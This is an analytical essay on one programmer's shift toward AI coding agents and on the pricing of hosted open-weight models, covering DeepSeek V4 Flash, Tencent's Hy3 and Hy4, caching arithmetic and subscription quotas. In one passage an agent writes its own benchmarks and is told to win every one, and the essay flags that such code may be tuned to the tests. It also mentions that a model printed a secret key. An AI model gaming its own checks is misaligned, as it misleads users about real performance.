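Zitron's predictions about the technology have since fared badly. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) recalls that in 2024 he could quote many companies reporting no business effect from AI, and that he repeatedly predicted the models would not improve enough to change this. Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, notes that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% the following year. These predictions don't settle whether OpenAI's investors will get their money back.

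### The change of mind about coding agents

In May 2025 Woolf had little desire to try coding agents such as Claude Code. He had heard of people who accidentally spent hundreds of dollars and still didn't have working code. Nine months later he published *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (2026), about how he had changed his mind.

Woolf had finished a small Python package for using Google's image generator. In a cautious first experiment, he gave the code to several new models on OpenRouter and asked them to find and fix problems. They added useful documentation and tidied up parts of the code. He doesn't name or rank the models.

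Meanwhile, Woolf's coworkers were recommending Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. He found it unhelpful for data science because it wrote overlong notebooks. In November, though, it did the tedious work of adding an image-slicing feature to his package, with a few errors that were easy to fix.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days before Thanksgiving. Woolf asked it for a program that would collect information about every video on a YouTube channel, a job he had once done himself and could therefore judge. It worked the first time, on up to 20,000 videos, and the code was sturdier than his own from 2021. (It also printed his secret access key on the screen.)

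Then he moved on to Rust, a fast programming language that he didn't know well. For years he had tested new models by asking for a Rust program that draws word clouds, but the results were always half-finished, even after further prompting. Opus 4.5 made a package that turns icon fonts into images, a music composer that runs in a text terminal, and a physics simulation with more than 10,000 bouncing balls. The composer had many interface bugs because the model couldn't see the screen, and Woolf found them with his five years' experience as a software tester.

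The more serious work was on speed. Woolf had OpenAI's Codex models and Claude Opus take turns at rewriting standard data science algorithms in Rust, with instructions to cut the running time while keeping the answers close to those of a trusted version. Codex often made the code 1.5 to 2 times faster, and Opus then sped it up by more than that again. Woolf measured these results on his own MacBook:

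| Algorithm | Speed against an existing Rust package | Speed against the usual Python package |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, which draws maps of embeddings | 2–10 times | 9–30 times |
| HDBSCAN, which finds clusters | 23–100 times | 3–10 times |
| Gradient-boosted trees, which make predictions | 1.1–1.5 times | 24–42 times for training, 1–5 times for predicting |

These are large gains, but Woolf's agents also wrote the benchmarks. For boosted trees, the rival Rust package was four times faster at first, so Woolf told Opus 4.6 to make his version win every benchmark, and it did. Code tuned to win a known set of tests may do less well on other data. Woolf told the agents not to game the tests, and admitted that machine learning code needs extra care before release. He published one package, for the same kind of nearest-match search he had used on the *Magic* cards. It ran up to five times as fast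 as the standard numpy library on a Mac, but slower on Windows and Linux.

Woolf described Opus 4.5 and its successors as an order of magnitude better than coding models from a few months earlier. But he had also changed how he instructed the agent. Before the YouTube test, he gave it a long file of rules for writing code, and he wrote a much more detailed prompt than Anthropic recommended. He suspected that the rules file might be the main difference between people who got good results from agents and people who didn't. He doesn't report giving Sonnet 4.5 the same file and prompts, so some of the improvement he credited to the model could have come from the instructions.

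The Rust word clouds are harder to explain that way, because older models had failed at them for years. Willison (2026) recommended the post as one of many accounts of agents becoming good in November. He then asked Claude Code for a word cloud program in Rust himself and got one.

### When the strongest model is the cheap one

Woolf gives no bill for any of these projects, so the post can't show that Opus was good value in dollars. It does suggest why a programmer might pay for the strongest model anyway. A rough formula, which is not Woolf's, is

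$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{c + r}{p}$$

where $c$ is what the model charges for an attempt, $r$ is the cost of a person's time to check it, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that checking takes half an hour, at $25. A cheap model that charges $0.50 and succeeds 40% of the time costs about $64 per finished task. A strong one that charges $5 and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $33.

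If a program can do the checking, $r$ falls to almost nothing and the cheap model becomes the less expensive choice, at $1.25 compared with $5.56 for the strong one. This was partly true of Woolf's speed tests, because the agents could read the benchmark results themselves. The formula also assumes that a weak model will eventually succeed. On the Rust word clouds, $p$ had been close to zero, so a lower price could not make up the difference.

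None of this is an argument for proprietary models over open-weight ones. Every coding model Woolf names in the post is proprietary: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the unnamed models he used on OpenRouter may have had open weights, but they only reviewed a finished package. His before-and-after comparison is between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and he doesn't report giving an open-weight model any of the Rust projects.

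## May 2026 onward: the price and quality of hosted open-weight models

Coding agents use far more tokens than the classifiers and chatbots Woolf had built before, and in May 2026 he complained of their "drastically rising cost". On May 25, he saw that two Chinese open-weight models were ahead of Claude by more than 50% in OpenRouter's weekly ranking of models by tokens handled. He knew one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as a fast and cheap model that came fairly close to the leaders. He had never heard of the other, Tencent's Hy3 preview, and found hardly anyone discussing it.

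### Who was using Hy3 preview?

Woolf tried Hy3 preview to see if it was a good model that people had overlooked. After "some nonscientific testing" he judged it to be level with other Chinese models and not close to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. He published no prompts or scores, but a commenter who maintains several language-model benchmarks had results that roughly matched his assessment. The model's best placing was 10th of 36, and its worst was 60th of 81, on word puzzles from the New York Times.

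Usage of Hy3 preview barely fell when OpenRouter began charging for it about 8 May, and the ranking covered a week when users were paying, so the earlier free offer did not seem to explain the model's popularity. Woolf also looked for a popular app that had made the model its default, but the top five apps accounted for less than 1% of the model's traffic. The only seller, SiliconFlow of Singapore, had done little business on OpenRouter before Hy3 arrived. Woolf guessed that a single large app, unconnected to Tencent, was using the model to process data.

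That is plausible, but OpenRouter published token counts but not customer counts, so nobody outside the company could check it. Willison made this complaint in the online discussion of the post, and an OpenRouter co-founder agreed that the company should publish something about it. Woolf suggested counting API keys that had each spent at least $100. Another commenter read OpenRouter's app list as showing that a program called Hermes Agent accounted for 65% of usage. That is hard to reconcile with Woolf's figure, unless the 65% covers only traffic from named apps.

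Others objected to the comparison with Claude because OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, and most of Anthropic's API customers go directly to Anthropic. One reply was that the ranking is still a market signal. That seems right if the market is people who can easily switch models, but the ranking doesn't show that Hy3 was used more than Claude overall.

### Why a coding agent pays for the same text again and again

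A language model keeps no memory of the previous request. Whenever an agent opens a file or runs a test, it sends the whole conversation again with the new result at the end. If the first request contains $C$ tokens and every turn adds $k$ more, the total input after $n$ turns is

$$nC + k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

In *Watch out for cache read costs*, the blogger Alderson works through a hypothetical session that starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per turn. The formula gives about 2.2 million input tokens for 20 turns and about 33 million for 100 turns, which is nearly fifteen times as much input for five times as many turns.

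Most hosts use prompt caching to avoid repeating all that work. As a model reads each token, it calculates numbers that it uses again when it reads or writes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the text up to that point, so the host can store and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. The customer then pays a lower cache-read price for the repeated part.

Woolf found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically charged 10% of the input price for cache reads, while SiliconFlow charged 44% for Hy3 preview and DeepSeek charged 2% for V4 Flash. He attributed DeepSeek's low price to a new caching method introduced with V4. According to Alderson, DeepSeek's compression shrinks the cache for a million tokens to about 5 gigabytes, small enough to move from scarce GPU memory to flash drives.

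The effective price of input is therefore

$$P_{\rm eff} = P\,[(1-h) + hc]$$

where $P$ is the list price, $h$ is the share of input that comes from the cache, and $c$ is the cache-read price as a fraction of the list price. Woolf took the effective prices from OpenRouter, which calculates them from actual use. Hy3 preview listed at $0.066 per million input tokens and effectively cost $0.034. V4 Flash bought from DeepSeek effectively cost $0.018, although its list price was higher.

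Rearranging the formula gives the cached share, $h$. This arithmetic is the author's, not Woolf's. For Hy3 preview, $h$ is about 0.87. For V4 Flash, it is about 0.84 at the $0.10 list price Woolf quoted. DeepSeek itself charged $0.14 for fresh input and $0.0028 for cached input, exactly Woolf's 2%, which puts $h$ at about 0.89. The two models' customers reused nearly the same share of their input, so the difference in effective price came mainly from $c$. At DeepSeek's 2% rate, Hy3 preview would have cost about one cent per million tokens.

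Individual customers can do much better or worse than these averages. Woolf wrote that buying a key directly from DeepSeek would work the same as going through OpenRouter, but several commenters disagreed. One had paid DeepSeek $0.57 for 135 million input tokens, nearly all of them cached, and OpenRouter $0.81 for 6 million, about 32 times as much per token. The two jobs may have been different, and someone from OpenRouter said the company hadn't seen the problem in its own tests. Still, anyone choosing V4 Flash for its cache price should check that they are getting it.

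### Most of the tokens, less of the bill

Woolf calculated from Hy3 preview's usage page that 98% of tokens were input, and presented this as typical of language model APIs. That generalization is shaky because the page covers only one model, and Woolf guessed that its traffic came largely from one customer. Later in the post, Woolf gave 98% as input's share of costs, which is wrong because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

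At DeepSeek's May prices for V4 Flash, 98 million input tokens would have cost $1.76 with caching and two million output tokens $0.56, making input 76% of the bill. Without caching, the same input would have cost $13.72, or 96% of the bill, so the discount Woolf praised also makes output a larger share of the bill. In Alderson's examples, where output is less than half a percent of the tokens, input accounts for between 86% and 95% of the bill, depending on the model and the length of the session.

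Woolf's practical point still holds after the correction. Input still makes up most of the bill, and its list price is a poor guide to what it will cost. Alderson compared two proprietary models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly cheaper than Claude Opus 5 for his 20-turn session, at $2.16 against $2.32. At 100 turns it was more expensive, at $36.20 against $21.34, because OpenAI doubles its input price for requests longer than 272,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash would have cost $0.19 at the prices before August.

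### Avoiding DeepSeek's servers

The cheapest way to use V4 Flash was to send prompts to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had said on OpenRouter that it trains on customers' prompts. Woolf called this a legitimate concern and noted that some people may not be legally allowed to send it their data.

A customer with that worry could buy V4 Flash from another provider, but those providers charge 20% to 50% of the input price for cache reads. At the $0.10 list price, with 89% of the input read from cache, the effective price would be $0.029 to $0.056. The customer would then pay $2.90 to $5.60 for 100 million input tokens instead of $1.80, a large percentage increase but only a few dollars. One commenter's employer, though, banned Chinese software altogether, which would presumably rule out the model on any host.

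Hy3 preview had a single seller and a restrictive licence, so it offered no such choice. On 6 July Tencent released the finished Hy3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026) noted in *tencent/Hy3* that it would be free on OpenRouter until 21 July. A commenter who ran their own tests reported that the model had gone from "unusable" in the preview to "competitive" in the final version, so Woolf's verdict on quality shouldn't be applied to the later model.

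The new licence did not make Hy3 cheaper. Maxim, a software company that tracks model prices, lists it at $0.13 on OpenRouter, about twice the preview's price. Doubleword's *Hy3* page lists $0.14 for immediate requests, with no discount for cached input. Running an agent that reuses most of its context would therefore cost about four times the preview's effective price on Doubleword.

### Subscriptions and the quota resets of July

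Woolf still thought that subscriptions such as Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were the best value for anyone who regularly used up their limits. He saw V4 Flash as an option for customers who had reached those limits and needed a bit more to finish a project. It cost less than buying extra usage from Anthropic or OpenAI and didn't require another subscription.

In July, Woolf described moving from the $20 Codex plan to the $100 one, partly because he kept hitting the five-hour usage limit. A week's quota on the new plan was worth $25 if he used all of it. He used the full quota by watching the usage page and setting phone reminders for when each limit renewed.

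At API prices, $25 wouldn't have covered one of Alderson's 100-turn sessions on GPT-5.6 Sol. Woolf's quota lasted most of a week with GPT-5.5, and he found that GPT-5.6 Sol used it up at about the same rate, even with a prompt running at all times. He gave no token counts, but the subscription was evidently far cheaper than paying OpenAI by the token. The same $25 would have bought about 130 of those sessions on V4 Flash. A subscriber who is happy with V4 Flash, the weaker model, gets much more work for the money, but Woolf wanted the stronger one and wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol lived up to the hype.

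OpenAI then reset everyone's weekly quota six times between 9 and 17 July, generally without warning, and gave users two more resets that they could save for later. Woolf usually had at least half of his quota left when a reset came, and felt that he had wasted about $12 each time. He knew how complaining about free stuff sounded, but he was inventing projects just to use up his quota, and wondered if he was burnt out.

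He also offered what he called the cynical explanation, that resets stop heavy users from trying competitors when their quota runs out. He had no evidence of OpenAI's motives, and the company also used resets to make up for technical faults. But OpenAI does have this incentive, because subscribers pay nothing extra for tokens until their quota runs out. A cheap open-weight model can compete on price only after that point, which subscribers rarely reach when resets are frequent.

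### DeepSeek raises its prices

In May, Woolf wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if V4 Flash's usage spiked within a few weeks, once people noticed the price. The spike came in August, helped by an improved version that DeepSeek released on 31 July. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "openrouter"*, thought the new version might be the best value available. A chart from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it about 50 on an index of general ability, at about three cents per task, while the models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) called it the fastest-growing model ever by token usage.

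The bargain lasted about two weeks. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that from 16 August V4 Flash's output would cost $1.32 per million tokens at peak hours and $0.66 at other times, up from $0.28. Anthropic was charging $50 for the same amount of output from Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably". It was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public.

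DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page for early September lists peak hours as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays. American office hours fall entirely outside these periods, but European users pay double for much of the morning. Cached input now costs about 3% as much as fresh input, which is still very low.

| Model and seller | List price | Cache-read price | Effective price |
|---|---|---|---|
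| Hy3 preview, SiliconFlow, May | $0.066 | $0.029 | $0.034 |
| V4 Flash, DeepSeek, May | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.018 |
| V4 Flash, DeepSeek, September, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.031 (calculated) |
| V4 Flash, DeepSeek, September, peak | $0.44 | $0.014 | $0.061 (calculated) |
| V4 Flash, Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.028 (calculated) |
| Hy4 preview, busiest seller, November | $0.834 | $0.042 | $0.107 |

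Prices are per million input tokens, and calculated prices assume that 89% of the input comes from the cache. At off-peak rates, DeepSeek's V4 Flash now costs almost what Hy3 preview cost in May. The price on Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page is slightly lower still, if Doubleword can reuse as much input, though the company mainly sells delayed batch processing and limits immediate requests. Woolf's "microeconomic check" therefore applies to DeepSeek too, because other hosts can undercut it on its own model.

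### Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 preview on 28 August, and within days Woolf commented on its "ludicrous traction" on OpenRouter. It had handled trillions of tokens in a couple of days, more than GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, had in a week. This time he looked first at the cache-read price, which was 5% of the input price when, in his words, "everyone is still doing 10%/20%". He thought that might make Hy4 more compelling, but he didn't comment on its quality.

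But a cached-token rate of 5% of a high list price can be more than 22% of a low one. OpenRouter's *Hy4 preview* page for mid-November gave a typical list price of $0.834, so a cached token cost six times what DeepSeek charged off-peak for V4 Flash and twice what Doubleword charged. Hy4 customers reused more of their input, about 92% at the busiest seller by the effective-price formula, but still paid over three times as much for input as they would have with Hy3 preview. Competition had little effect on the price. Of the six companies selling Hy4, four listed the same rate, one charged 10% less and one charged 25% more.

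### Models that fit on a laptop

Woolf is not known to have published an opinion on running language models at home in 2026. The closest is his small Mistral test from December 2023, and local models have improved greatly since then.

On 14 August Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison reported that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind the new 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its score is also close to that of the V4 Flash update from two weeks earlier. In *166 posts tagged "local-llms"* (2026), Willison describes using Qwen on a laptop to interpret another model's raw weights, a task researchers had demonstrated with GPT-6 Astra.

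Benchmark scores don't measure how long users wait for a response. Willison (2026) puts the main complaint in the title, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, and each unnecessary token is more annoying on a slow machine. Willison's laptop was a high-end MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Someone who tried the model on a laptop with 32 gigabytes and no separate graphics card reported that it never started thinking. Another user advised against using local models without an RTX 5090 or better, and still thought the results "dumber" than Claude Code's.

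Saving money is still a weak reason to buy such a machine. Alderson's 100-turn session would cost about $0.39 on V4 Flash at DeepSeek's off-peak prices for September. Someone would need to run about 2,500 of those sessions at home to save $1,000, before paying for electricity. DeepSeek's customers discovered better reasons over the summer. A model on one's own laptop doesn't send prompts to a company that trains on them, and no provider can suddenly double the price of using it.
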